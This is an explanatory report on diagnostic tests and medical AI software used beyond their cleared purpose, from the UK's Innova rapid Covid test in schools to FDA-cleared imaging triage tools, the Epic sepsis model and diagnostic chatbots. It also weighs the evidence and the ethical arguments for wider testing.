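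Using rapid tests to find cases has risks too. People may treat a negative result as permission to be less careful, and a false positive makes a healthy person isolate. In studies of nearly 4,000 schoolchildren, 17 tested positive on the Innova test, and PCR confirmed only three of those results. Because falling infection rates were making false positives more likely, Deeks and others campaigned in March 2021 for routine PCR checks on pupils who tested positive, and the government adopted them. A second test can correct a false positive within a day or so, but nobody retests people who go back to work after a negative result.

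Ministers had shown that they understood the danger of using tests to rule out infection. In April 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, said he would not approve an antibody test that gave false comfort in three-quarters of cases, because doing so would have put people with coronavirus back on hospital wards.

### Daily tests instead of isolation

Pupils who had been in close contact with a case normally had to stay at home for ten days. A government handbook of 4 January 2021 let schools offer these pupils the option of attending if they agreed to daily tests for seven days. The tests were therefore being used to rule out infection in a group with an above-average risk of it. According to Wise's BMJ report from that month, *Covid-19*, the MHRA told the government on 12 January that it had not approved the kits for daily testing of contacts, because it was concerned that negative results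 would give false reassurance. The Guardian revealed this two days later.

The department replied that it did not need approval. The exceptional authorisation covered people testing themselves at home, whereas in schools trained staff supervised the swabbing and processed the test. *MHRA approval not needed for key part of schools testing plan* (Tidman, 2021) reports that the department considered this arrangement close enough to the manufacturer's instructions for professional use, and that the government emailed schools to reassure them.

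The MHRA agreed on the legal point. In *Rapid Covid tests not authorised to keep close contacts in school*, it told Carr that supervised testing fell within the manufacturer's intended purpose and was "not subject to our approval", but said that it still advised close contacts to isolate.

The department may have been right about the law, but supervision did not resolve the agency's concern. A trained supervisor can improve the swabbing and the reading of the result, which probably makes the test more sensitive. A negative result still has to be reliable enough to justify sending a close contact into a classroom. The intended use specified who would operate the test and what it would detect, but not what a school could do with a negative result.

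The department also called the scheme part of an "ongoing evaluation". Wise found that schools had not been told this and there was no process for informed consent or proper data collection. The department mentioned pilots in 28 schools, colleges and other settings, but did not show whether they had measured transmission. On 20 January the government paused daily contact testing in most schools because a more transmissible variant was spreading, and it later set up a randomised trial.

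There was also very little evidence on how well the test worked in children. The evaluation of Innova by the government's laboratory at Porton Down and the University of Oxford included four school studies and reported the test's specificity in them. Deeks points out that the first version of the report said none of the children had a PCR test to confirm the result. The chief investigator later wrote that the samples did have negative PCR results, and Deeks could not establish which account was right. Neither account gives the test's sensitivity in children, which would require finding the infected pupils who had tested negative. A 2022 Cochrane update that separated adults from children found that rapid tests were on average 10% less sensitive in children, though there were still few data.

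### How many infections the test missed

The Innova test found fewer infections when less specialised people used it. The first three rows below come from the Porton Down and Oxford evaluation, and the last comes from a large field study of self-testing that the department ran between November 2020 and January 2021. All four compare the test with PCR.

| Who used the test | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
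|---|---|---|
| Laboratory scientists | 79.2% | 72.8 to 84.6% |
| Trained health workers | 73.0% | 64.3 to 80.5% |
| Test-centre staff following a protocol | 57.5% | 52.3 to 62.6% |
| People testing themselves | 50% | 45.8 to 55.7% |

Skill probably explains only part of the decline, because the studies also tested different people, and a test looks better in a group carrying more virus (the spectrum effect). But the test-centre and self-testing figures are the most relevant to mass testing, because most people took the test in similar conditions.

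The government's press release of November 2020 gave an overall sensitivity of 76.8%, which came from the laboratory stage of the evaluation. Deeks criticises the release for ignoring the field result of about 58%. The government's advisory group on mass testing had considered scenarios with 80% sensitivity but none as low as 58%.

Two studies of people without symptoms gave even lower figures. In Liverpool's mass-testing pilot, the test detected 40% of infections overall. The University of Birmingham tested 7,189 students before Christmas and found two PCR-confirmed infections. The researchers ran PCR on a random sample of about a tenth of the negatives and found six more, which suggests the test had missed about 60 infections among all the students. That gives a sensitivity of only 3.2%, although with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 15.6%. All six students had very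 little virus, and the researchers could not tell whether these students were about to become infectious or had already recovered.

### What a negative result tells a close contact

The predictive value of a negative result depends on how likely infection was before the test. The table uses the test-centre sensitivity of 57.5%, a specificity of 99.7%, and an assumed prevalence of infection of 1% in the general public and 10% in close contacts.

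| | General public | Close contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Infected | 100 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | about 58 | 575 |
| Missed | about 42 | 425 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 30 | 27 |
| Correctly cleared | about 9,870 | 8,973 |
| Risk of infection after a negative result | 0.4% | 4.5% |

A negative result cuts the odds of infection by a little more than half in both groups. For a member of the public, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.4%. For a close contact, it falls from 10% to about 4.5%. A contact who has just tested negative is therefore still more than four times as likely to be infected as an untested member of the public. Even with the sensitivity laboratory scientists achieved, the contact's risk would be 2.3%.

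The 10% is an assumption, and it is probably too high for schools. *SARS-CoV-2 Circulation in the School Setting* pooled 15 studies of contacts in education and found that about 2.5% became infected. The studies varied widely, however, and the figure reached 13.5% in a large outbreak at a high school in Jerusalem. At 2.5%, a negative result lowers the risk to about 1.1%, roughly the table's figure for an untested member of the public. Daily testing may therefore be reasonable for ordinary school contacts, but not in a large outbreak or in a household where someone is ill.

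Repeating the test should help, but the results are not independent, because someone who swabs badly on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. If they were independent, an infected pupil would have less than an 8% chance of testing negative three days running. Cochrane's March 2021 review update found no studies of the accuracy of repeated rapid testing. An infected pupil is also in class on every day that the test is negative. When people are tested only once, before an event, there is no later test that could find a missed infection.

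### Whether the missed people were infectious

Defenders of the test replied that the comparison with PCR was unfair. PCR can detect traces of virus in people who are no longer infectious, and keeping those people at home prevents no infections. Bell argued that the two tests should give different results because a rapid test measures infectiousness, while PCR finds "bits of RNA". The government repeatedly said that the test detected over 95% of people with high viral loads, and later that it had 95% sensitivity for infectious people.

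People with more virus are on average more infectious, and rapid tests are more likely to detect them. A sensitivity of 57.5% against PCR therefore understates how much transmission the test could prevent.

The 95% figure has much weaker support. Deeks traces it to an experiment in which laboratory staff added known amounts of virus to samples. In Liverpool, according to Mahase, the test missed three in ten people with the highest viral loads. Deeks similarly reports that it detected only 60% of infections with between 100,000 and 10 million copies of viral RNA. Scientists also have no agreed way to establish whether someone is infectious. In July 2021 the department classified people with over a million copies per millilitre as highly likely to be infectious, and most people with fewer as having little or no infectious virus, but it based these limits on expert advice. Without an agreed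 standard, the 95% claim cannot be confirmed, though it could still be true.

For close contacts, the test's sensitivity for infectious people matters a great deal. If 500 of the 1,000 infected contacts in the table are infectious on the day, a test with 95% sensitivity would clear 25 of them. At 70%, the rate suggested by the Liverpool results, it would clear 150.

The defence is also weaker for contacts than for the general public. In a random sample, many people with low viral loads are recovering. Close contacts were exposed recently, so more of those with low viral loads may be at the start of an infection and have much more virus the next day. Daily tests can detect the infection then, but someone who tests only once before an event may become infectious soon after the test.

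### The June extension and the advisers' letter

The authorisation was due to expire on 22 June 2021. On 10 June, the FDA warned Americans to stop using Innova's tests and throw them away, partly because Innova had distributed them in the United States without authorisation. The British health department reviewed the warning and found no new risk to the British public. The government was then advising people to test themselves twice a week, and withdrawing Innova's kit would have stopped the programme because, according to MedTech Dive, it was the only one cleared for self-testing in Britain.

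On 17 June the MHRA extended the authorisation until late August. City A.M.'s *Test and Trace* reports that the agency shortened the extension from six months to two. In the extension letter, MHRA (2021) continued to allow repeated testing to find cases and added "one-off testing prior to an activity to reduce risks". It still excluded daily testing of contacts.

This combination was odd. Contacts are at higher risk, which is a reason to exclude them, but a large trial of daily contact testing was already under way in schools. One-off testing before an activity was also a form of "test to enable", which the agency had declined to support in December for lack of evidence. The phrase "to reduce risks" could refer either to a sensible extra precaution at an event that would go ahead anyway or to testing for an event that would go ahead only because everyone had tested negative.

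On 8 July, the MHRA's expert advisory group on diagnostic tests asked the agency to withdraw permission for one-off testing before activities. In MHRA IVDEAG's *Authorisation of special use of DHSC COVID-19 (Innova) Self-Test Kit* (2021), the group's chair, Martin Myers, and its other available members distinguished between "red light" and "green light" tests. They accepted Innova as a red-light test, on which a positive result means stop, preferably with a PCR test to confirm it. They advised that the test was not sensitive enough for a negative result to serve as a green light, and that none of the department's measures to reduce the risk appeared likely to work.

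The advisers also found a contradiction between the authorisation and the kit's own instructions. According to the instructions, a negative result meant that users were probably not infectious, but did not guarantee that they were free of Covid. As the advisers understood it, the authorisation let people act as if it were a guarantee. This reading may overstate what the MHRA meant by reducing risks, but it fairly describes how an employer or event organiser might use a negative result.

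The advisers were surprised that the department had not applied for a CE mark for self-testing after six months of use. They also wrote that nobody appeared to have evaluated the test's sensitivity when people tested themselves. The department had done so in the self-testing study that produced the 50% result. Deeks dates the analysis to early January 2021, but the department did not publish it until April 2024. The regulator's experts were therefore arguing against the green-light use without one of the most relevant results.

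The MHRA's director of devices replied to the letter in detail, according to Deeks, who belonged to the advisory group. The same month, following the group's advice, new regulations required the lower end of the confidence interval for a Covid antigen test's sensitivity to be above 60%. In the table of users, the results for laboratory scientists and trained health workers would meet this standard, but those for test-centre staff and self-testers would not. Deeks concludes that the Innova test did not meet it.

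### One department with several roles

The advisers were also concerned that the health department was the self-test's legal manufacturer and distributor and also decided how people should use it. When the FDA issued its warning, the department investigated its own product and found no problem. The advisers wanted the MHRA to treat this finding as a manufacturer's comment and obtain independent evidence.

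The MHRA was not fully separate either. It is an executive agency of the same department, and in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), its former chief executive described being accountable to health ministers. Formally, the Secretary of State, "acting as the MHRA", granted the December 2020 authorisation in response to a request from his own department.

The department also controlled most of the evidence. Deeks reports that it commissioned every evaluation of Innova in Cochrane's 2021 review except the one at Birmingham. One of the department's studies compared four rapid tests in autumn 2020. Among people with moderately high viral loads, Innova missed 22% of infections and Abbott's Panbio test missed 11%. The reports of November 2020 and January 2021 gave only Innova's results, and the results for the other three tests did not appear until May 2021. Innova may have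 been cheaper or easier to supply, but outsiders could not judge the choice without the comparison.

Combining these roles made practical sense in an emergency, because someone had to take legal responsibility for a self-test and the department could buy and distribute kits faster than a company could have obtained normal approval. The agency also refused some of the department's requests, over "test to enable" in December and daily contact testing in June. But a manufacturer that wants a wider use for its test ordinarily has to persuade both a regulator and a buyer. Here the department was both manufacturer and buyer, and by January 2021 it had spent at least £1.5 billion on rapid tests.

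### The trial of daily testing in schools

Daily testing of contacts in place of isolation, the use the MHRA kept excluding, has the best evidence. *Study‐design in pandemics* describes a trial that randomly assigned 201 English secondary schools and colleges between 19 April and 10 May 2021. In 99 of them, close contacts isolated at home as usual, while the other 102 offered contacts daily tests instead. The trial ran until 27 June, and 162 schools took an active part. The researchers used national PCR records to count infections in most of the others too.

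*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, a Cochrane review, describes the daily testing routine in schools. Contacts without symptoms swabbed their own noses under supervision when they arrived, and school staff processed the tests. Those who tested negative went to class but still had to isolate after school and at weekends. These restrictions ended after five negative tests over seven days. Anyone who tested positive isolated for ten days, and the school began testing that person's contacts.

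The researchers wanted to show that daily testing was not much worse than isolation, which they defined as ruling out an increase in infections of 50% or more. Young, Eyre and colleagues published the results in the Lancet in September 2021. Each week there were 59.1 symptomatic infections per 100,000 students and staff in the isolation schools and 61.8 in the daily-testing schools. After adjustment for differences between the schools, the rate with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). Daily testing therefore met the researchers' criterion, and an increase of more than about a fifth is unlikely.

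The trial's conditions were more favourable than those in the example of the close contact, which helps explain the apparent inconsistency. Few school contacts were infected, so missed cases were rarer. Pupils tested repeatedly, under supervision, and stayed away from other people outside school hours. The schools also tested contacts with Orient Gene's test instead of Innova's. In the department's comparison of four tests, Orient Gene's had missed somewhat fewer infections than Innova's at moderately high viral loads.

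Isolation also prevents less spread in practice than it would if everyone complied. *Feasibility and acceptability of daily testing at school* cites evidence that as few as 11% of contacts without symptoms may fully comply with isolation outside school. A pupil who is told to stay at home but meets friends in the afternoon can still spread the virus. Daily testing can therefore be a reasonable substitute even if it is less effective than perfect isolation, and the trial compared it with isolation as people actually practised it.

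The trial also has limits. Only 42% of the contacts in the daily-testing schools took part, which made the two groups of schools more alike and any harm harder to detect. A margin of 50% is generous for a disease that spreads from person to person, although the final result was well inside it. The expected benefit was also uncertain, because the difference in Covid-related absence (1.34% of school days with daily testing and 1.62% with isolation) was not statistically significant. While the trial was running, Deeks and others wrote in the BMJ that it was unethical to expose schools to this risk as the Delta variant spread.

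Later evidence mostly supports the trial. The rapid review *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reports that daily contact testing was no worse than isolation in both British randomised trials and in a third study of a different design. One modelling study concluded that such schemes could not contain outbreaks, so the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying pupil-to-pupil SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, note that isolating contacts reduced transmission but could keep large numbers of pupils out of school.

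The trial is good evidence for supervised daily tests in schools, with isolation the rest of the time. It provides little evidence about a single unsupervised test at home before a concert or care home visit, which is much closer to what the MHRA authorised in June 2021.

In 2021, a parliamentary committee complained that it was unclear why and how people should use rapid tests in different settings. According to The BMJ, it wanted any plan to consider the tests' accuracy, their purpose and the risk of false reassurance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published on 19 November 2026, covers the British system up to June 2022. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry found the country badly unprepared and made nine recommendations. It also found that people who had to isolate received too little financial and practical help. If a future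 government provides that help and more people stay at home, a test that releases contacts from isolation will have to be more sensitive to avoid causing harm.

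## Medical AI software used beyond the task it was cleared for

American clearances for diagnostic software are often more explicit about what people may do with a result than the Innova test's intended use was. Under some clearances, the software may only move a scan up the queue and a doctor must still read every scan, yet hospitals have used such software to help with the reading. Other programs search scans for diseases the scans were not ordered to check for. A widely used sepsis alarm and general-purpose chatbots have influenced diagnosis without clearance.

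### Clearance by comparison

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A program that only transcribes a doctor's notes would probably fall outside the FDA's authority (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025), but the agency could regulate the same program once it began suggesting diagnoses.

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. The riskiest products need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness directly. A new type of product with moderate risk can take the De Novo route, in which the agency creates a category and writes rules for it. Later products can then use the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology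 must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Nearly all medical AI devices reach the market through 510(k). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. Only six devices had a reported randomised trial. The predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared under 510(k), need not contain any AI, according to FDA draft guidance reposted by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy. More than a third of the AI devices in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) had non-AI devices as their first-generation predicates.

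Small differences between a product and its predicate can add up over several generations. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the ancestry of 98 programs that help radiologists find, diagnose or prioritise disease. One family began in 2018 with OsteoDetect, which looks for bone fractures. The maker of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, claimed equivalence to OsteoDetect, and the makers of later breast cancer programs claimed equivalence to Transpara. In another family, the predicate for a program that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound was one that examines breast ultrasound. A program for spotting a collapsed lung also had a predicate designed to find broken bones.

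One reason is that the FDA's categories can be broader than the products that prompted them. The first program in the second family, QuantX, was for breast lesions, but its category covered any lesion suspicious of cancer, on several kinds of scan. The category could therefore include programs that look for prostate lesions or lung nodules, though it does not obviously cover heart disease. Innolitics' *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* examined 1,457 AI records and found at least 85 products whose predicate was for a different part of the body.

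The maker of a breast program in one of these chains still normally submits tests of it on its own task, rather than relying on fracture data alone. But because each program is compared with an earlier one, if the FDA accepted accuracy on stored scans for the first, later makers can usually offer the same, and none of them has to show that patients do better. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13 of the 98 programs, and only two of those reported prospective trials. The FDA's 1994 approval of PSA testing similarly lacked evidence that patients did better.

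Makers can also advertise more than a device's clearance covers. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the advertising and clearance of 119 devices and found clear discrepancies in 12.6%. The makers of some of these devices advertised AI that the clearance did not cover.

### Sorting the queue and reading the scan

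Triage software checks scans for emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain, and alerts a doctor to read the urgent ones first. Under the FDA's rule for this category, which Innolitics reproduces, the software must not remove any scan from the queue or direct attention to a specific place in the original image. Diagnostic software may do more, such as marking a suspicious spot and estimating how likely it is to be cancer.

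When triage software misses a bleed, the consequences depend on whether doctors are using it to rule bleeds in or out. In rule-in use, the radiologist still reads the scan in its usual order, and the patient loses only the time an alert would have saved. In rule-out use, a doctor treats the absence of an alert as an all-clear, and the patient may go home with the bleed.

In 2018 the FDA authorised the first stroke program of this kind, which looks for a blockage in a large artery of the brain. Its statement of intended use said that doctors should not rely on it to make or confirm a diagnosis. The FDA issued a warning, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because reports from hospitals suggested that doctors might not know this. The warning said that a scan without an alert could still show a blockage, and that some programs do not check every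 artery.

An FDA-funded study then tested two stroke programs at two American medical centres. According to the American College of Radiology (2023), the programs did about as well in the largest arteries as their makers had reported, but worse in smaller ones. The programs sent alerts straight to doctors' phones, with little or no warning that the alerts were for triage only. A stroke doctor could therefore see a result before a radiologist had checked it, and might mistake it for a diagnosis.

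The best-documented case of triage software in a diagnostic role is CINA, made by the French company Avicenna.AI. The FDA cleared it in June 2020 to flag suspected brain bleeds and blocked arteries, but according to the clearance, it is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device". The US Department of Veterans Affairs used it in a national network of radiologists who read scans remotely. These radiologists could view its output as an overlay while interpreting a scan, and it functioned as "an adjunctive diagnostic support tool", according to *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026).

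*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), an earlier evaluation in the same network, can be compared with the study that supported CINA's clearance. The network's radiologists found a bleed in 2.7% of scans. The first figure in the bottom row is CINA's calculated performance at that prevalence if it had been as accurate as in its clearance study.

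| Brain bleeds | Clearance study | Veterans' network |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 814 | 61,704 |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Specificity | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Correct alerts at 2.7% prevalence | 50% | 21% |

Bleeds were so rare that half of CINA's alerts would have been wrong even at its original accuracy. Its accuracy was lower, which reduced the share of correct alerts to about one in five. *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists image artefacts, calcium deposits, old strokes and the after-effects of surgery among the causes of false alarms.

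The software also missed 384 bleeds that radiologists reported. The true number may be higher, since the evaluation treated the radiologist's report as correct and so could not count a bleed that both missed. Scans with a false alert took about a minute longer to read than other scans without a bleed, which added up to roughly 77 hours over 14 months. Some of those scans were probably harder to read and would have taken longer even without the alert.

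The radiologists showed little sign of relying too much on CINA. In Del Gaizo's survey of 65 of them, only two said they trusted the software when it disagreed with their first impression. Four (6%) said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result, but people may not notice or admit this habit, so the survey cannot establish how often it happens. About a third felt legally vulnerable if they overruled the software, and fewer than a third would recommend keeping it.

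This kind of software may not always help with its official task either. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a prospective study at one American hospital in which a commercial triage program did not speed up reports on scans with brain bleeds. A hospital that has paid for a program that doesn't speed up reports has some reason to look for another use for it.

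### Looking for other diseases in the same scan

A chest CT for suspected pneumonia also shows the heart, where calcium in the coronary arteries is a sign of artery disease. Software can measure that calcium automatically, which is an example of opportunistic screening. *Coronary artery calcium score* points out that the patient needs no extra radiation or appointment. Americans had about 24.5 million CT scans covering the chest in 2023, so the benefit could be large if even a small share revealed people who needed treatment.

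NOTIFY-1, a randomised project at Stanford, tested whether anyone would act on such a finding. The researchers ran software on old chest scans of people with no known artery disease and no prescription for statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). The software flagged coronary calcium in 424 of the 2,113 patients who met the first criteria. The researchers excluded many of these after checking their records, and a radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173 of the remaining 194. The researchers then sent about half of these 173 patients, and their family doctors, a picture of the calcium and the guidelines on statins.

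Within six months, 44 of the 86 notified patients (51%) had a statin prescription, compared with 6 of the 87 others (7%). The notified group also had more tests for coronary artery disease, and 13 of its patients (15%) had at least one.

This is strong evidence that a notification changes treatment. Statins prevent heart attacks in people at raised risk, so some of the patients probably benefited, but the project was far too small and short to measure the benefit. *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Dudum) reports a follow-up trial that tested notification in real time and again looked at statin prescriptions. Introducing an interview about that trial, the American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026) says that more research is needed on how best to turn such findings into better care.

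CorCal Outcomes, a trial described in AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium*, did count heart attacks and similar events. It found no difference in major events between patients whose doctors decided on statins from a calcium measurement and patients whose doctors used ordinary risk factors such as blood pressure. There were fewer events than expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Its result suggests that the patients in NOTIFY-1 might have done as well with an ordinary risk assessment. However, hardly any patients in NOTIFY-1's control group got a statin, so the realistic alternative to a notification was often no treatment.

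Cancer is a harder case, because a false alarm leads to more scans or a biopsy instead of a prescription. PANDA, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without the injected dye that normally makes such tumours visible. A hospital in Ningbo has used it in a clinical trial since November 2024. The Decoder's *AI tool catches pancreatic cancer in routine scans before symptoms appear* gives the number of scans and cancers, and R&D World the number of alerts:

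- The software analysed more than 180,000 scans of the abdomen or chest.
- It flagged about 1,400 patients.
- Doctors decided that about 300 of them needed further checks.
- About two dozen had cancer, 14 of them at an early stage.

About one alert in 60 was correct, although the software wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the scans. Reviewing the alerts spared about 1,100 people any follow-up, and there was roughly one cancer for every 12 people who were then investigated. These figures do not include cancers that the software missed.

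The New York Times' *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China* quotes the head of the hospital's pancreatic department as saying, "I think you can 100% say AI saved their lives". He may be right about some patients, because surgery can sometimes cure pancreatic cancer when it is found early. But nobody has compared these patients with similar patients whose scans the software did not check, and because survival is counted from diagnosis, an earlier diagnosis makes it look longer even if the date of death doesn't change. Overdiagnosis is less of a worry than with prostate or thyroid cancer, since most pancreatic cancers kill quickly, but it is still possible with less aggressive tumours, such as the rarer type that one patient in the story had.

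The patients had also come to hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, which pancreatic cancer can cause. The software was therefore partly helping to diagnose people with symptoms, and it may perform worse in people scanned for unrelated reasons, such as a car accident. Alibaba says that the FDA has given PANDA "breakthrough device" status, which speeds up the agency's review but does not allow the company to sell the software.

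Kwee, Yakar and colleagues (2023) oppose the whole practice of looking for unrequested findings. In *Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?*, they argue that radiologists already carry out untargeted screening on a massive scale, and that this screening does not clearly satisfy any of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles. In one of their examples, a 72-year-old woman had a chest CT for breathing problems. It showed an unclear spot in her liver, and over the next three years she had two needle samplings, five MRI scans and another liver test before doctors concluded that the spot was harmless.

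As a remedy, they propose using AI to black out the organs unrelated to the doctor's question, while keeping the full scan in an archive. Many radiologists at their own hospital in Groningen already leave incidental thyroid nodules out of their reports, which is a sensible response to what happened in South Korea. Blacking out whole organs is riskier. As they acknowledge, pneumonia can cause abdominal pain, so hiding the lungs could conceal the cause, and most patients want doctors to find everything.

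Their objection is strongest against software that searches for anything unusual. Coronary calcium is different because doctors know what it means and have a cheap, well-tested treatment. If a hospital judges each finding separately, as is done with the conditions on a newborn screening panel, it could reasonably turn on a program that detects coronary calcium and leave off one that detects spots on the liver.

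Patients may not know when software is used beyond the task it was cleared for. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, an interview study, warns that a heart tracing taken for chest pain can turn into screening for future disease without the patient's understanding or consent. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* suggests letting patients decline uncertain results when software also analyses their eye photographs for heart or memory problems.

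Asking patients for permission would respect them but might not change much. *Acceptability of adding a non-contrast abdominal CT scan* reports on people who were offered an abdominal scan along with their lung scan. Almost all who accepted had decided immediately, before hearing about benefits or harms, and several called it a "no brainer". If people agree this readily, their consent cannot replace evidence that the extra search benefits them.

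### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic hospital records, built a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and can alert staff when it is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic had not obtained FDA clearance for it, so no outside body had checked its accuracy before hospitals began using it.

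Researchers often summarise such a model by its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares Epic's own figure of 0.76 to 0.83 with the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found in 2021, when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model flagged 18% of all stays at the alert level that Wong and colleagues examined, but it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

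In a later test, the early model's AUROC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment.

A hospital record contains doctors' suspicions as well as patients' symptoms. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, an antibiotic or a test for lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The model uses the order as input and raises the patient's sepsis risk score. The alert then reaches a doctor who is already treating the patient.

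Such a model can look accurate even if it never identifies a patient whom doctors have overlooked. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 70 develop sepsis. Doctors suspect it in 60 of them and order blood cultures, and they also order cultures for 60 patients who do not have it. A program that only checks whether a culture was ordered would have a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%, but it would miss all ten patients with sepsis whom the doctors did not suspect.

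The culture order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction, so it passes the standard checks for the more usual error, in which a model learns from information that arrives too late, such as a discharge diagnosis. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models had only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no test results, vital signs or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that had the full record.

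A model that learns from doctors' actions can still be useful, for example in deciding which patients already under treatment need intensive care. But its overall accuracy is not evidence that it can warn doctors before they suspect anything, and a hospital that assumes so is using the model for a different purpose, even if the patients and the disease are the same. The model may also do worse in a hospital whose doctors order tests at different times or for different reasons.

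Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. The newer version appears to be much better. Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 overall, and of 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. The old criticism therefore should not be applied to the new model. But a doctor may have been concerned for an hour before ordering anything, so even the second result cannot prove that the model's prediction came before the doctor's concern. AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms nurses have to answer or whether more patients survive.

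### Chatbots with no cleared medical use

Many people now describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot or paste in a test result and ask what is wrong, and some doctors do the same with difficult cases. This differs from off-label use of a cleared test because the chatbot has no medical indication. Nobody has specified which patients or diseases it is for, or what level of certainty should be required before it tells someone not to worry.

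American regulation in 2026 still depends on intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from what the company says about its product. A chatbot advertised for diagnosing disease would be a medical device, but a company that presents it as a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis can usually stay outside the rules, even if it knows many people ignore the advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors. The legal exemption behind that guidance applies only where a health professional can check the basis for the advice, so it does not cover software that diagnoses patients directly.

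This approach makes sense for a search engine or a medical textbook, which people also use to diagnose themselves. It fits less well when the product asks follow-up questions and names a likely disease, as a doctor would. But a rule based on what users do would be hard to apply, because the same person may use the product both to find a recipe and to ask about a rash.

Companies publish their models' scores on medical questions, but scores for a model alone may be a poor guide to how well people do with its help. Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 British adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the cause might be and where to seek help. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever method they normally would. The chatbot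 users often failed because they left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from several. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for details a patient has not mentioned.

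## Moral arguments for wider use, and rules proposed to limit it

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chooses to, but most of the other expansions happened because a doctor, company or government offered a test more widely. Supporters usually give one or more of five moral reasons: earlier detection is better, people have a right to know, the new use is no different from an accepted one, the information exists anyway, and refusing access is unfair. Each reason is persuasive for some tests, but it depends on facts about the particular test that supporters often assume without checking.

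### Earlier detection is better

Early detection helps with some diseases, as newborn screening for PKU shows. Surgeons can often remove a small tumour completely but can rarely cure a cancer that has spread, so it seems obvious that finding cancers sooner will save lives.

To show that finding a disease early helps, researchers have to establish that the disease would have caused harm, that treatment works better before symptoms than after them, and that the benefit outweighs the harm to everyone else who takes the test. The NHS-Galleri trial of a multi-cancer blood test, whose fuller results appeared in mid-2026, has not yet shown this. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) reports 14% fewer stage IV diagnoses among people offered the test. According to NHS-Galleri, the reduction in stage IV diagnoses of 12 fast-growing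 cancers increased from 9% in the first yearly round to 26% in the third. But stage III diagnoses rose, so the combined total of stage III and IV diagnoses did not change.

Doctors also diagnosed 3,637 cancers in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. They would have found some of the 237 extra cancers later, and others might never have caused harm, but nobody yet knows how many. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research told Pulse Today that favourable secondary findings in such a trial are "hypothesis-generating, not proof of benefit".

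An earlier British trial, UKCTOCS, supports his caution. In that trial of about 200,000 women, yearly blood tests with follow-up scans cut stage IV diagnoses of ovarian cancer by about a quarter but did not significantly reduce deaths from the disease. Galleri may do better, since it looks for different cancers, but researchers will need a few more years to measure its effect on deaths.

### A right to know

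Patients have to live with their disease, so they have a strong claim to any information about it. A person who learns of an untreatable illness can still decide whether to have children, how to spend their savings or whether to join a drug trial. A doctor who withholds the result in effect makes some of those decisions for the patient.

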